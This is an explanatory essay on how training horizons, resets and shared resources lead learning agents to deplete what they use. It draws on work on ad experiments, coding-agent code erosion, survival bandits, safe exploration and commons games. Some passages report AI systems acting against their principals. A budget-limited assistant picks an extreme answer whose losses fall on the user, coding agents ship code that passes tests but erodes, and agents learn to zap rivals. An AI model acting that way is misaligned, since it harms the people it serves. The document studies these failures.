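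Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how they measured this slow effect at Google. Firms normally use A/B tests, which show two versions of a page to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. Running such a test for longer didn't work, because the immediate effect of changing the ads was so much larger that small seasonal shifts in it could hide the gradual change in users.

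After the test, the team therefore showed both groups the same page, so any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what users had seen before. To track the change during the test, each day they also compared long-term users of the new version with a fresh group who saw it only that day. Users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, and a typical study took about three months. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) traced the change to the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked.

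Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. The team itself reported that this was good for both users and the business. To make this change, Google needed to measure a downside of showing ads that its usual tests missed, but it didn't need to become more patient or care more about its users.

Most tests at other firms are also short. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the experience of experts from 15 online platforms. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, typically lasting three days to three months. The experts agreed that a change that helps in the short run rarely does harm in the long run. In 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the results after two weeks and after two months would have led to the same decision 95% of the time. But that comparison can't detect damage that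 takes more than two months to appear.

The exceptions include lowering content quality and pushing online game players to spend more, both of which resemble overfishing. Facebook switched off some of its quality rules for a random group of users, who were more active after one month but less active after two years. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. A firm can therefore run thousands of experiments and miss this kind of damage if each one ends before users have time to react.

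## What happens when training hides the consequences or the damage cannot be undone?

Training can hide the consequences of depletion from an agent, however patient the agent is, just as short experiments can hide them from a firm. The environment may reset or the run may end before the consequences appear. Training without resets exposes the agent to them, but the agent may then do permanent damage before it learns what causes it.

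### Resets that come too early

An episode has to last long enough for damage to reduce the agent's reward. In the GovSim lake, two months are enough for a sole owner, since taking 50 tons and then 100 earns 150, while emptying the lake at once earns only 100. In the slower lake, with a growth rate of 0.2 a year, restraint earns 105 tons instead of 100 over two years, a difference that random variation could easily hide, but it earns 145 over ten years. The walleye agents that learned to wait about eight years after a good breeding year could not have learned this in five-year episodes.

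Resets can also help, because they let a learner empty a simulated lake of fish many times and see what follows, which no real fishery allows. They do harm only when they happen before the consequences of an action appear. The lone apple picker learned restraint through repeated trials like these, because its episodes continued long after a patch had become bare.

### Coding agents and their own code

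Software can degrade in a similar way. An agent that adds each feature in the quickest way may leave code that passes its tests but makes the next feature harder to add. Suppose developers train the agent on separate tasks, each starting from a fresh copy of a repository (a project's stored code), and reward it when the tests pass. The agent never has to add a later feature to the code it wrote, so its reward doesn't reflect how hard that code is to extend.

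Most coding benchmarks have the same gap, since they give an agent one complete specification and score the result once. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) instead has agents repeatedly extend their own programs. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 steps, and at each step the agent receives only the new request and the code it has already written. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. It is then asked to add two more languages, then new kinds of search, then three further languages. An agent that built the first version around Python alone has to rewrite much of it.

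They scored the code's structure as well as its correctness. Their measure of "structural erosion" starts from the number of independent paths through each function, its complexity, and gives the function a weight of

complexity × √(lines of code).

Erosion is the share of the program's total weight in functions with complexity above 10. A function with complexity 20 and 100 lines weighs 200, as much as ten functions with complexity 4 and 25 lines each. A program made of those eleven functions would score 0.5. A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known patterns of wasteful code.

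None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the steps. Erosion rose during 77% of the runs. In one, the main function of Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps. The table compares the agents' code with 473 open-source Python projects. The growth figures for the human projects are medians.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
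| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The comparison of growth rates is rough because a step means something different in each column. An agent step is a request that adds a whole feature, while the human steps are the intervals between randomly sampled changes to a project.

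The average cost per step more than doubled from the start to the end of a problem, and the share of steps at which agents passed the core-feature tests fell from 65% to 36%. Worsening code may explain part of this, but later requests may also be harder. Separating the two would require giving some agents clean code to continue from. *SlopCodeBench* also cites EvoClaw, another 2026 benchmark that makes agents build on their own code. Pass rates there fell from 80% to 38%.

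Telling the agents to write better code helped at first. With a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, though it passed every test at only 9.2% of the steps. In most cases the code still got worse at about the same rate as before, but GPT 5.4's code improved over the run with this prompt. The agents could evidently write cleaner code than they did by default.

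It's plausible that training on separate tasks produced this default, but the benchmark doesn't test that. A direct test would compare two copies of a model, one trained on separate tasks and the other on long sequences in which it had to keep working with its own code. The newest models in the study were GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.7, and later ones may do better.

### Evolution without resets

Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier removed resets in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023). They let thousands of simulated foragers evolve on a 200 by 400 grid for a million steps. Food regrew faster where more food was nearby, as in the apple game, and a little appeared at random elsewhere. The foragers received no reward. A forager died if its energy fell too low and reproduced if it kept its energy high enough for long enough. Each offspring appeared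 next to its parent, with a slightly altered copy of the parent's neural network.

Food was plentiful at first, and the most common agents moved fast and ate whatever they met. After about 200,000 steps, food had become scarcer, and more agents began to stay in one place, eating only occasionally while the food around them spread. Both types then coexisted.

To check whether this was restraint, Hamon and colleagues took 50 agents from the end of the run and placed each alone in small test areas with different amounts of food. They measured how often each agent ate when food was in view. Nine of the 50 ate less readily when food was abundant than when it was scarce. Food didn't regrow during these tests, so the nine were following a habit that had been useful in the world where they evolved.

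In that world, sparing food mostly benefited the agent that spared it and its descendants, who inherited the spot. Hamon and colleagues suggest that producing offspring nearby may have favoured restraint for this reason, but they didn't test the idea. When they allowed reproduction in the test area, agents ate more after newcomers appeared and then slowed down again.

The experiment shows that sustainable foraging can evolve without resets, but not that removing resets is enough. Three of the five runs collapsed after several generations, and the detailed results come from one of the other two. A run with resets but otherwise the same rules would have been a useful comparison. The collapses also show a drawback of running without resets. Evolution can favour restraint after a local shortage because some agents survive it, but if the whole population dies out, no agents are left to evolve.

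### When the owner knows the last month

A run that ends for good creates a similar problem to a reset, even for an owner who understands the lake perfectly. Suppose a sole owner of the GovSim lake knows that the twelfth month is the last and values later catches as much as earlier ones. We can find the best plan by backward induction, solving the last month first and then working back.

In month 12, any fish left in the water are worth nothing to the owner, who therefore catches them all. In month 11, each ton left behind becomes two tons to catch in month 12, up to the fiftieth ton, so the owner leaves 50. The same reasoning applies to month 10 and every month before it. Let Vₙ(S) be the most that the owner can catch in n remaining months from a stock of S tons, where S is at least 50. Then

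V₁(S) = S, V₂(S) = S + 50, and in general Vₙ(S) = S + 50(n − 1).

For a full lake and twelve months, this gives the 650 tons mentioned earlier. More training would only make the owner empty the lake on time more reliably.

In this simple case the damage comes only in the last month, but it starts earlier if the owner can't catch everything at once. Suppose the boats can land at most 60 tons a month. The best plan is then to catch 50 tons a month through month 9, 55 in month 10, and 60 in each of the last two months. The lake holds 90 tons of fish at the start of month 11, 60 at the start of month 12, and none at the end. A fishing licence with a fixed expiry date gives its holder the same incentive.

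If the end comes at random, and the owner learns of it only after fishing, a constant chance of ending works like the discounting described earlier. In the slower lake, the owner keeps only about 22 tons in the lake if the chance is 10% each year, and empties it if the chance is above one in six.

Keeping the end date secret doesn't help much if the owner knows the latest it could be. If the end is equally likely to come in any of the next k years, the chance that this year is the last is 1/k, which rises as the years pass and k shrinks. In the slower lake, the owner leaves fewer and fewer fish, then takes them all once only six possible years remain.

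A learner that can't observe the date can't wait until month 12 to empty the lake, because it has to treat every full lake alike. Catching half each month yields 600 tons, while emptying the lake at once yields 100, so it learns restraint. (In principle, it could fish slightly too much each month and infer the date from the shrinking stock.) Hiding the date can therefore prevent the learner from emptying the lake at the end, provided that episodes are long enough for restraint to yield the larger total catch.

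### Agents that can run out of resources

An agent can also end its own operation by running out of money or by annoying its users until they leave. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a model called a survival bandit. The agent has a budget, b, and repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards. Gains add to the budget, losses reduce it, and the run ends if the budget reaches zero.

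An agent with a budget of 10 can't lose more than 10, even if its action costs 100. Its effective reward is the larger of R and −b, where R is the actual reward. The person or firm that employs it, its principal, may have to bear the remaining 90. The value of an action to the agent is therefore

expected reward with losses capped at b + expected value of continuing if it survives.

The cap makes risky actions more attractive, while the value of continuing makes the agent more careful.

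In the main example, the budget is a user's accumulated satisfaction with an AI assistant, and the user leaves if it runs out. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extreme one. The table shows the average rewards when one round remains and the budget is 10.

| Action | Possible rewards | Actual average | Average to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
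| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With a low budget and few rounds left, the agent chooses the extreme answer, although the moderate one is better for the principal. With a low budget but many rounds left, it asks for more detail, because it would lose all later rewards if it lost the user. With a large enough budget, it gives the moderate answer. The principal can therefore be worst off near the end of a run with a depleted budget, when the agent has few future rewards to lose.

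Raising the penalty for a disastrous answer from −100 to −1,000 would change nothing in the last row, because the agent still couldn't lose more than 10. Rewarding a safe alternative can work. If the principal added more than 8 to the reward for asking for more detail, the agent would prefer to ask in this last round. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that such rewards can steer the agent away from a bad outcome if some other action shares no possible outcomes with the harmful one. Without such an action, they can't guarantee this. A longer horizon can also make the agent more cautious, because it has more to lose by going broke.

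Five language models also played a small version of the game. Each model started with 1 dollar and had three rounds. A silver coin always paid 1 dollar, while a golden coin won or lost 10 dollars with equal chances, and the game stopped if the money ran out. The prompt told the models to maximize expected returns. All three reasoning models chose the golden coin first when they had room to think, but chose silver when told to think as little as possible or when the game lasted ten rounds. The two models without extended reasoning always chose silver.

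Gold was the correct answer to the question they were asked. The best plan that starts with the golden coin leaves the player with 6.88 dollars on average, compared with 6.50 if the player starts with silver. But if someone else has to pay a bankrupt player's debts, that plan leaves the two of them with only 1.25 dollars on average, while three silver coins would have left them with 4. The test used only a few prompts, so it illustrates how better reasoning can make the principal worse off but doesn't show how often models behave like this.

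The model assumes the agent already knows the odds. The budget changes only through the agent's rewards, so it doesn't regrow on its own. The model therefore applies more directly to money or a user's patience during one conversation than to a fishery.

### Traps that a learner must try in order to understand

An agent that doesn't know what its actions will lead to has to explore, and some actions can't be undone. Suppose an agent must choose between two unmarked doors, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. With no other information, it can only guess, and it can't go back if it guesses wrong. Theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake or that the environment resets.

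Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show what can happen without such an assumption. They consider agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal. This means that, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, the gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best value any policy could achieve from the agent's current position shrinks to zero over time with probability 1. An agent stuck in a trap can still meet this definition, because nothing better is possible from where it is.

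Even this modest-looking standard is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no way for the agent to approach maximum reward forever. They prove that any event will then either happen or eventually become inaccessible to an agent that meets the standard. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning unable to destroy itself. The result also applies to other events, such as the permanent collapse of a lake.

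The proof starts from an agent that has tried something several times and given up. Another possible environment would have behaved identically so far, but in it one more try leads to maximum reward forever. The agent can't tell which environment it is in, and the guarantee requires it to do well in both, so it can never stop trying. If each attempt carries at least a 1% risk of disaster, the agent's chance of avoiding disaster is at most 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

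The result depends on requiring a guarantee that the agent will find the best policy, and Cohen and colleagues conclude that we should require something else. An agent that weighs possible environments by their probability may decide that an experiment isn't worth the risk, and so give up that guarantee, as people do all the time. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tried it.

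### Asking a mentor for help

One alternative is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from watching. A proof shows that the chance of handing over falls to zero over time, and that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor would from the same position. The proof assumes, among other things, that the mentor's true policy is among those Mentee considers possible. It doesn't guarantee safety, since Mentee can still enter a trap by mistake when it acts on its own beliefs.

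Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on small grids where about a fifth of the squares held permanent traps. The mentor avoided traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee averaged more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

Mentee is an idealized agent that reasons over every computable environment, which no real computer can do. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a simpler test for when to ask. Its agent needs to recognize when a situation is unlike any in which the mentor has already advised the action it is considering. The agent's goal is to keep the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round close to the mentor's. Because these chances multiply, a 99.9% chance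 of safety per round leaves only a 37% chance over 1,000 rounds.

One proof shows that, in the worst case, an agent that asks a mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of rounds grows, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. This happens because the mentor's rule can have so many separate parts that the agent never asks about most of them.

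The positive result adds the condition that the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. The agent uses a standard learning method to predict what the mentor would do and asks for help when the situation is too unfamiliar. As the number of rounds grows, both the share of rounds in which it asks and its total shortfall in safety compared with the mentor go to zero. Because the guarantee is relative to the mentor, it offers little protection if the mentor is unsafe.

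*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning high rewards, without resets. It compares the agent and the mentor from the same starting point, so an agent that falls into a trap is penalized for the lost reward at every later step. Even so, the agent's average shortfall per step relative to the mentor goes to zero as the run gets longer.

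The agent may need help for a very long time, though. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the guaranteed limit on the share of steps where the agent asks for help shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the length of the run. Ignoring constants, the limit for a run of a million steps is about 3% when n = 1, but 53% when n = 10. The method also needs a perfect way to measure how unfamiliar a situation is. Plaut and colleagues say it isn't ready for practical use.

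Both guarantees also assume that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. A lake with a collapse line can break this assumption. With 10 tons in the GovSim lake, a mentor could safely catch 5, because the remaining 5 would double. The same catch from 9.9 tons would leave 4.9, and the lake would never recover. The two situations look almost identical, so the agent might not ask the mentor. The agent could safely apply the advice "leave 5 tons" in both cases, unlike "catch 5 tons". But to choose that form of advice, someone would already need to know that the lake's recovery depends on how many fish remain.

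## Why do patient users still overuse a resource they share?

A sole owner of the GovSim lake with γ above one half does better to leave a ton of fish to double than to take it now. But if five fishers split next month's fish equally, a fisher who leaves a ton gets back only 0.4 tons, so taking it is better even with γ = 1. With two fishers, the one who leaves a ton gets back exactly one ton, so any discounting makes it better to take the ton now.

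This argument assumes that the fishers will catch everything next month, which is correct if they know next month is the last. Nobody then gains by leaving fish this month, so they empty the lake a month early, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. If five fishers know that the twelfth month is the last, they therefore empty the lake in the first month and get 20 tons each. A sole owner would wait until the twelfth month to empty it.

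When the fishing has no known end, the others may leave some fish. Suppose each of the other four always takes a tenth of whatever is in the lake. If a fisher spares a ton and it grows to two, the others take 0.8 tons and leave 1.2. A fisher with γ above 5/6 (about 0.83) now does better to leave the ton. Only the other fishers' behaviour has changed, not the fish or the fisher's patience. Much of the theory of shared resources is about what users can reasonably expect of one another.

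### Open access and the tragedy of the commons

*The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954) studies fisheries that anyone may enter. New boats keep arriving until fishing earns no profit. In the slower lake with rising costs, where a day's fishing costs 20% of the price of a ton, profit runs out when the stock is down to about 20 tons. At that size the stock grows by 3.2 tons a year, and catching those tons costs nearly as much as they sell for. A patient sole owner would keep the stock at about 58 tons and catch 4.9 tons a year, at a cost of about a third of their sale price.

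An owner with γ = 0 would also stop at 20 tons. Under open access, the fishers' discount factors make no difference, because a fisher who spares fish for later can't keep newcomers away from them. *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'* (Karpoff, 2021) quotes a 1919 report in which two US government biologists described this problem in Alaska. If one canning company spared fish for spawning, they wrote, its competitors would "thankfully accept and place in cans" whatever it spared.

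The problem got its usual name from the ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons". Hardin imagined a pasture open to all, where each herder gains by adding another animal, but the herders together ruin the grass. "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," he wrote. He used the example mainly to argue for limits on human population growth.

Karpoff objects that Hardin blamed freedom and rising demand, when the real cause is that nobody has exclusive rights to the resource. Two users can be enough to overuse it, as in the lake. The diagnosis affects the remedy, since Hardin favoured coercion while the economists who had studied the problem before him favoured assigning rights that people could trade. (The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented communities that manage shared resources under rules of their own.)

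Hardin also left out what each extra animal costs its owner. *On the sustainability of a common property resource* (Akao and Sorger, 2012) recounts Partha Dasgupta's objection that if this cost rises quickly with the size of the herd, herders stop adding animals before they ruin the pasture. Rising costs stop the boats at 20 tons for the same reason. But this protection weakens as technology improves. If cheaper boats halved the cost of a day's fishing, newcomers would keep arriving until only 10 tons were left, which would destroy a stock that can't recover from below 15 tons. In a later model by Dasgupta and others, a fall in harvesting costs, a growing population, or a sudden drop in the resource's productivity can each tip an unmanaged commons into ruin.

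Akao and Sorger distinguish open access from common property, where the number of users is fixed. When nobody else can enter, a user who leaves some of the resource can benefit from it later, depending on how much the others take.

### The great fish war

In *The Great Fish War*, Levhari and Mirman (1980) modeled two participants, such as countries disputing fishing rights, who share a stock of fish and each take account of the other's actions. The model extends easily to N players. In the model's units, an unfished lake holds 1. If the players leave y after fishing, the next period's stock is y^α, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, for example, a quarter of a full lake grows to half a full lake.

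Each player's satisfaction is the logarithm of their catch, so a little more fish is worth 1/c per unit to a player who already catches c. The players have the same discount factor, γ, and respond only to the current stock, not to what anyone did before. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In this equilibrium, every player takes the same fixed share, ω, of the stock, x.

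To find ω, suppose one player leaves slightly more fish than planned. Each extra unit left adds αy^(α−1) to the next period's stock. The other players then take (N − 1)ω of the increase. The player can catch the remaining share, m = 1 − (N − 1)ω, and leave the later stock as it would have been. At the best catch, the satisfaction lost now equals the discounted satisfaction gained next period:

1/(ωx) = γ × m × αy^(α−1) × 1/(ωy^α).

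This simplifies to y/x = αγm. For a sole owner, m is 1, so the owner leaves the fraction αγ of the stock. Sharing the stock therefore has exactly the same effect as multiplying the owner's discount factor by m. The fraction left is also 1 − Nω, and combining the two equations gives

fraction left = αγ/(N − (N − 1)αγ).

The table shows where the stock and catches eventually settle when α = 0.5 and γ is very close to 1. Without fishing, the lake would hold 100 tons of fish.

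| Players | Fraction left | Stock before fishing (tons) | Total catch per period (tons) | Catch per player (tons) | γ of a sole owner who leaves the same fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 33 | 22 | 11 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 17 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 9 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.18 |

Each of five perfectly patient players treats the lake as a sole owner with γ = 1/3 would, because the other four take two thirds of any increase in the stock. Each catches 2.8 tons a period, although an equal share of the maximum sustainable yield would be 5 tons. Patience still helps, but only up to a point: five players with γ = 0.5 would leave about 6% of the stock, and perfect patience raises that to only 17%.

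The stock survives in this model because its growth rate rises without limit as the stock shrinks. Few real stocks are so resilient. With five players, less than 3 tons remain after each period's fishing, and a population with a minimum viable size might die out at that level.

Antoniadou, Koulovatianos and Mirman (2007), in *Strategic Exploitation of a Common-Property Resource under Uncertainty*, prove a more general result. In every game of this kind that has exactly one equilibrium in which all players take the same fixed share, adding a player raises the total share taken, whether or not the stock's growth is random. Random growth doesn't change the shares in the original fish war. If the players dislike uneven catches more than logarithmic utility implies, riskier growth makes overuse increase faster as players join.

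### Equilibria in which users hold back

The theorem doesn't rule out equilibria in which players respond to the stock in a less regular way. In *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, Dutta and Sundaram (1993) studied all the equilibria of such games in which players respond only to the current stock. They found that these equilibria don't always lead to overuse. In one example, the players take less than would be best for the group. Even so, the players in every such equilibrium do worse than they could by coordinating.

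The GovSim lake shows how players can hold back without remembering anything. Suppose each of the five fishers takes 10 tons when the lake is full and tries to take everything when it isn't. Since growth in this lake isn't random, anything less than a full lake means that somebody took too much. A fisher who sticks to the rule gets 10 tons a month forever, worth 10/(1 − γ). The best way to cheat is to take all 60 tons that the others leave. Sticking to the rule is therefore better if γ is above 5/6. Carrying out the threat is also in each fisher's interest, because nobody can save fish that the other four are about to catch. (The lake's sharp 100-ton cap allows this equilibrium to reach the best possible total catch, which is impossible in the games that Dutta and Sundaram studied.)

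Yet the lake has another equilibrium, in which all five try to take everything in the first month. Other models also have both kinds of equilibrium. In *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* (1998), Gerhard Sorger proved that a sufficiently productive shared resource has infinitely many equilibria in which players base their actions only on the current stock. All of them lead to overuse, though in some the stock stays close to its most efficient level for arbitrarily many periods. With enough players, it is also an equilibrium for everyone to fish as hard as possible.

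Akao and Sorger go further and prove that almost any path of the stock, sustainable or ruinous, can be an equilibrium. The main restriction is that the next period's stock can't change too abruptly with the current one. But they choose the game to fit the path, with players who must be impatient enough and may value the stock itself as well as their catches. The result shows that the standard assumptions of economics don't by themselves imply ruin, though it doesn't mean that anything can happen in a particular lake.

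### Threats that depend on the past

Players who remember what others did can threaten to stop cooperating with those who take too much. Cave (1987) applied this idea to the fish war in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*. The players agree to restrain their catches, and if anyone breaks the agreement, they all return to the equilibrium in which they respond only to the fish stock. The threat is credible because no player can gain by being the only one to depart from that equilibrium.

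With five players and α = 0.5, such a threat can sustain the best plan for the group if γ is above roughly 0.6. At γ = 0.9, the players then leave 45% of the stock after fishing instead of 14%. Patience matters much more here than in the fixed-share equilibrium, because patient players care more about the catches they would lose if the agreement collapsed.

This is an example of the folk theorem, a general result in game theory. If the same game is repeated without a known end and the players are patient enough, they can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure against the others' worst punishment. Versions with more than two players add a mild technical condition. A fishery isn't quite a repeated game, since past catches change what is left to share. Cave found that threats can make all the players better off, but that repeated or severe violations limit how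 much they can still gain by cooperating. In GovSim, for example, if one fisher takes 60 tons from the lake, the players have nothing left to gain by cooperating.

The players may also prefer not to carry out a threat. Suppose one fisher takes 11 tons instead of 10, so that the lake starts the next month at 98 tons. If everyone then empties it as threatened, each gets 19.6 tons and nothing afterwards. Patient fishers would all rather forgive the extra ton and continue. If they forgive it by all taking equally less until the lake refills, each takes 9.6 tons that month. The overfisher has then gained 1 ton and lost 0.4, and so has a reason to overfish again.

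Cave therefore also looks for agreements that would survive if the players could renegotiate them. In the lake example, a fisher who took one ton too many could take 8 tons the next month while the others take their usual 10. The lake would be full again, and the overfisher would have gained one ton and then lost two. This deters small violations by anyone with γ above one half, but it can't deter a fisher who plans to take everything and has no reason to come back.

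Punishment matters most when overuse would be profitable without it. Walker, Weikard and Richter, in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Fish Pact under Endogenous Risk*, added a risk of permanent collapse to the fish war. In their main case, the risk is 2% per period if the countries leave half of the fish the lake can hold, and 10% if they leave a tenth. They asked whether a country would gain by leaving an agreement that includes everyone. When one leaves, the remaining countries choose the catch that is best for themselves as a group, without trying to punish the one that left.

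Walker and colleagues first compared only the stock levels at which the fishery would eventually settle. On that basis, the risk of collapse could keep any number of countries in an agreement, because leaving would cause the stock to collapse. But a country that leaves also gets the fish it catches while the stock is falling. Once they counted those catches, the full agreement was stable only with two countries, a low discount rate and a slow-growing stock. The fear of collapse can't replace punishment if a country earns enough while depleting the stock.

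### Why learners may miss the cooperative equilibrium

When restraint is an equilibrium, no user would gain by abandoning it alone, but that doesn't explain how users would come to restrain themselves. Suppose that γ is 0.9 in the GovSim lake, and that each fisher either follows the full-lake rule or grabs as much as possible in the first month. If all five follow the rule, each gets catches worth 100 tons in present value. A lone grabber gets 60. A fisher who follows the rule while anyone else grabs gets 10, and would have done better by grabbing too.

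| Other fishers who grab | Value of following the rule (tons) | Value of grabbing (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 |
| 1 | 10 | 35 |
| 2 | 10 | 27 |
| 3 | 10 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 |

Following the rule is better only if each of the others is at least about 77% likely to follow it. Fishers who can talk might become that confident by making an agreement. Learning programs usually begin by acting more or less at random, so at first they will seldom all hold back in the same month. Grabbing therefore works better early on, and as each program learns to grab, restraint becomes even less rewarding for the rest.

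A lone Q-learner loses its early preference for emptying the lake because it finds the lake full each time it has held back. In a group of five independent learners, which treat one another as part of the environment, a learner that holds back finds the lake full only if the other four held back too. If they didn't, it correctly learns that restraint isn't worthwhile with those four. It cannot discover what restraint would be worth if all five adopted it together.

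Levhari and Mirman's method of solving their model gives another reason to expect overuse. They started with a one-period game, in which the players take everything, and then added earlier periods one at a time. For five players with α = 0.5 and γ close to 1, the fraction left in the first period rises from 0 to 9%, then 13%, then 15%, and approaches 17%. Antoniadou and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of these games, this procedure leads to the fixed-share equilibrium with overuse. The proof concerns a calculation, but a learner whose estimates start at zero and gradually take in later rewards works similarly.

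Learners that find a cooperative equilibrium might still leave it, because they keep trying new actions. If each of five fishers overfishes as an experiment in 1% of months, there is about a 45% chance that at least one of them does so within a year. Under the full-lake rule, everyone then empties the lake. Making the overfisher repay two tons would avoid this, but the fishers would have to know who took the extra fish and remember it the next month, which a program whose only input is the current stock can't do.

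## What do groups of trained agents do to a shared resource?

When each agent in a group learns only from its own reward, the group usually depletes a shared resource. This gets worse as the agents become more skilled, because they take the resource faster than it can regrow. In one well-known experiment, the stock later recovered, but only after the agents had learned to remove one another from the game.

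### Twelve apple pickers

That experiment used the apple game in which a lone agent learned to harvest sustainably. Perolat and colleagues put twelve independent deep Q-learners, each with its own neural network, on a larger map. One agent could not strip it of apples, but several could do so easily.

In a group, the beam that removes another player for 25 steps becomes useful. Players get no reward for firing it and no direct penalty for being hit. But the target can't pick apples while it is removed, and the shooter loses picking time while aiming.

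One agent's score says little about how the group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures.

| Measure | Definition | Example for 12 agents and 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | All agents' apples divided by the number of steps | 1.2 if each collects 100 apples |
| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality | 1 if all collect the same, 0.08 if one collects everything |
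| Sustainability | Average step at which agents collect their apples | About 500 for steady picking, 250 if the apples run out halfway |
| Peace | Average number of agents in play | 12 if nobody gets hit |

With Rᵢ for the number of apples that agent i collects and N for the number of agents, equality is

1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N ΣᵢRᵢ).

### How skill stripped the map

At first, the agents moved at random and picked whatever apples they reached. They left plenty to regrow, so efficiency was close to its peak. Over about the first 900 episodes, they learned to head for dense patches. They also soon stopped firing the beam, because it brought them no benefit.

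From about episode 900, the agents picked so fast that the apples had no time to regrow, and the map was bare about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.

Every agent had become better at finding apples, as its reward encouraged, but in a group this can leave everyone worse off. Five fishers who could each catch at most ten tons a month would keep the GovSim lake full, but with better nets they could empty it in the first month. A lone fisher with better nets could still learn to hold back, but fishers in a group have less reason to because they share the loss.

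The apples began to recover at about episode 1,500. The agents had learned to hit rivals when apples were scarce, which left more for themselves, and they later learned to hit rivals when apples were more plentiful too. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels.

Games like this are called sequential social dilemmas because they last many steps and each agent gains by taking more, but every agent loses if they all take more. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) describes an earlier apple-gathering game with a similar link between scarcity and conflict. Agents trained with few apples fired at their rivals much more than agents trained with many.

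The recovery came from having fewer agents picking apples at once. If each agent is hit by the beam after every 50 steps in play, it spends a third of its time out of the game, and twelve agents put only as much pressure on the apples as eight that are always in play. Those still in play can pick freely without using up the apples. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, sustainability ended up considerably lower, and the agents often ran out of apples before the end of the episode. If the agents had learned to spare apples, they should have been able to do so without the beam.

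The fighting also went further than was good for the group. Perolat and colleagues took the policies learned after 3,000 episodes and mixed agents that fired the beam with agents that didn't. Each agent did better by firing whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium was for all twelve to fire. But the average return was highest when only five fired.

### Territory and inequality

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire the beam. It learned to stay in a small part of the map, drive the others away and harvest that area sustainably. The other eleven stripped most of the rest of the map, and the armed agent collected more apples than they did.

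The armed agent had become something like the sole owner of its territory. An apple it left there would probably still be there later, so it had a reason for restraint that the others lacked. Perolat and colleagues note that territories have also emerged in real fisheries and among people playing a similar game in the laboratory.

They then gave all twelve agents the beam again and tried maps with walls. The easier it was to keep others out of a region, the more unequal the results. Where each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to defend one took most of the apples for a long time, though its advantage eventually faded. When one region also had denser, faster-growing apples, the others never caught up. On maps with extra entrances or no walls, learning early gave no lasting advantage.

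### Newer tests

Later experiments show that the recovery isn't dependable. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) reproduced it with deep Q-learners, though in a single run. They then tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a newer and now more common method that adjusts an agent's policy directly in small steps. The PPO agents overharvested and never recovered with any settings or training length the researchers tried.

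One possible reason is that PPO learns only from recent games. Once every agent is grabbing apples, those games contain no examples of better behavior. A deep Q-learner also trains on stored experience from earlier games, which may include some from before the collapse. Caftory and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't test it.

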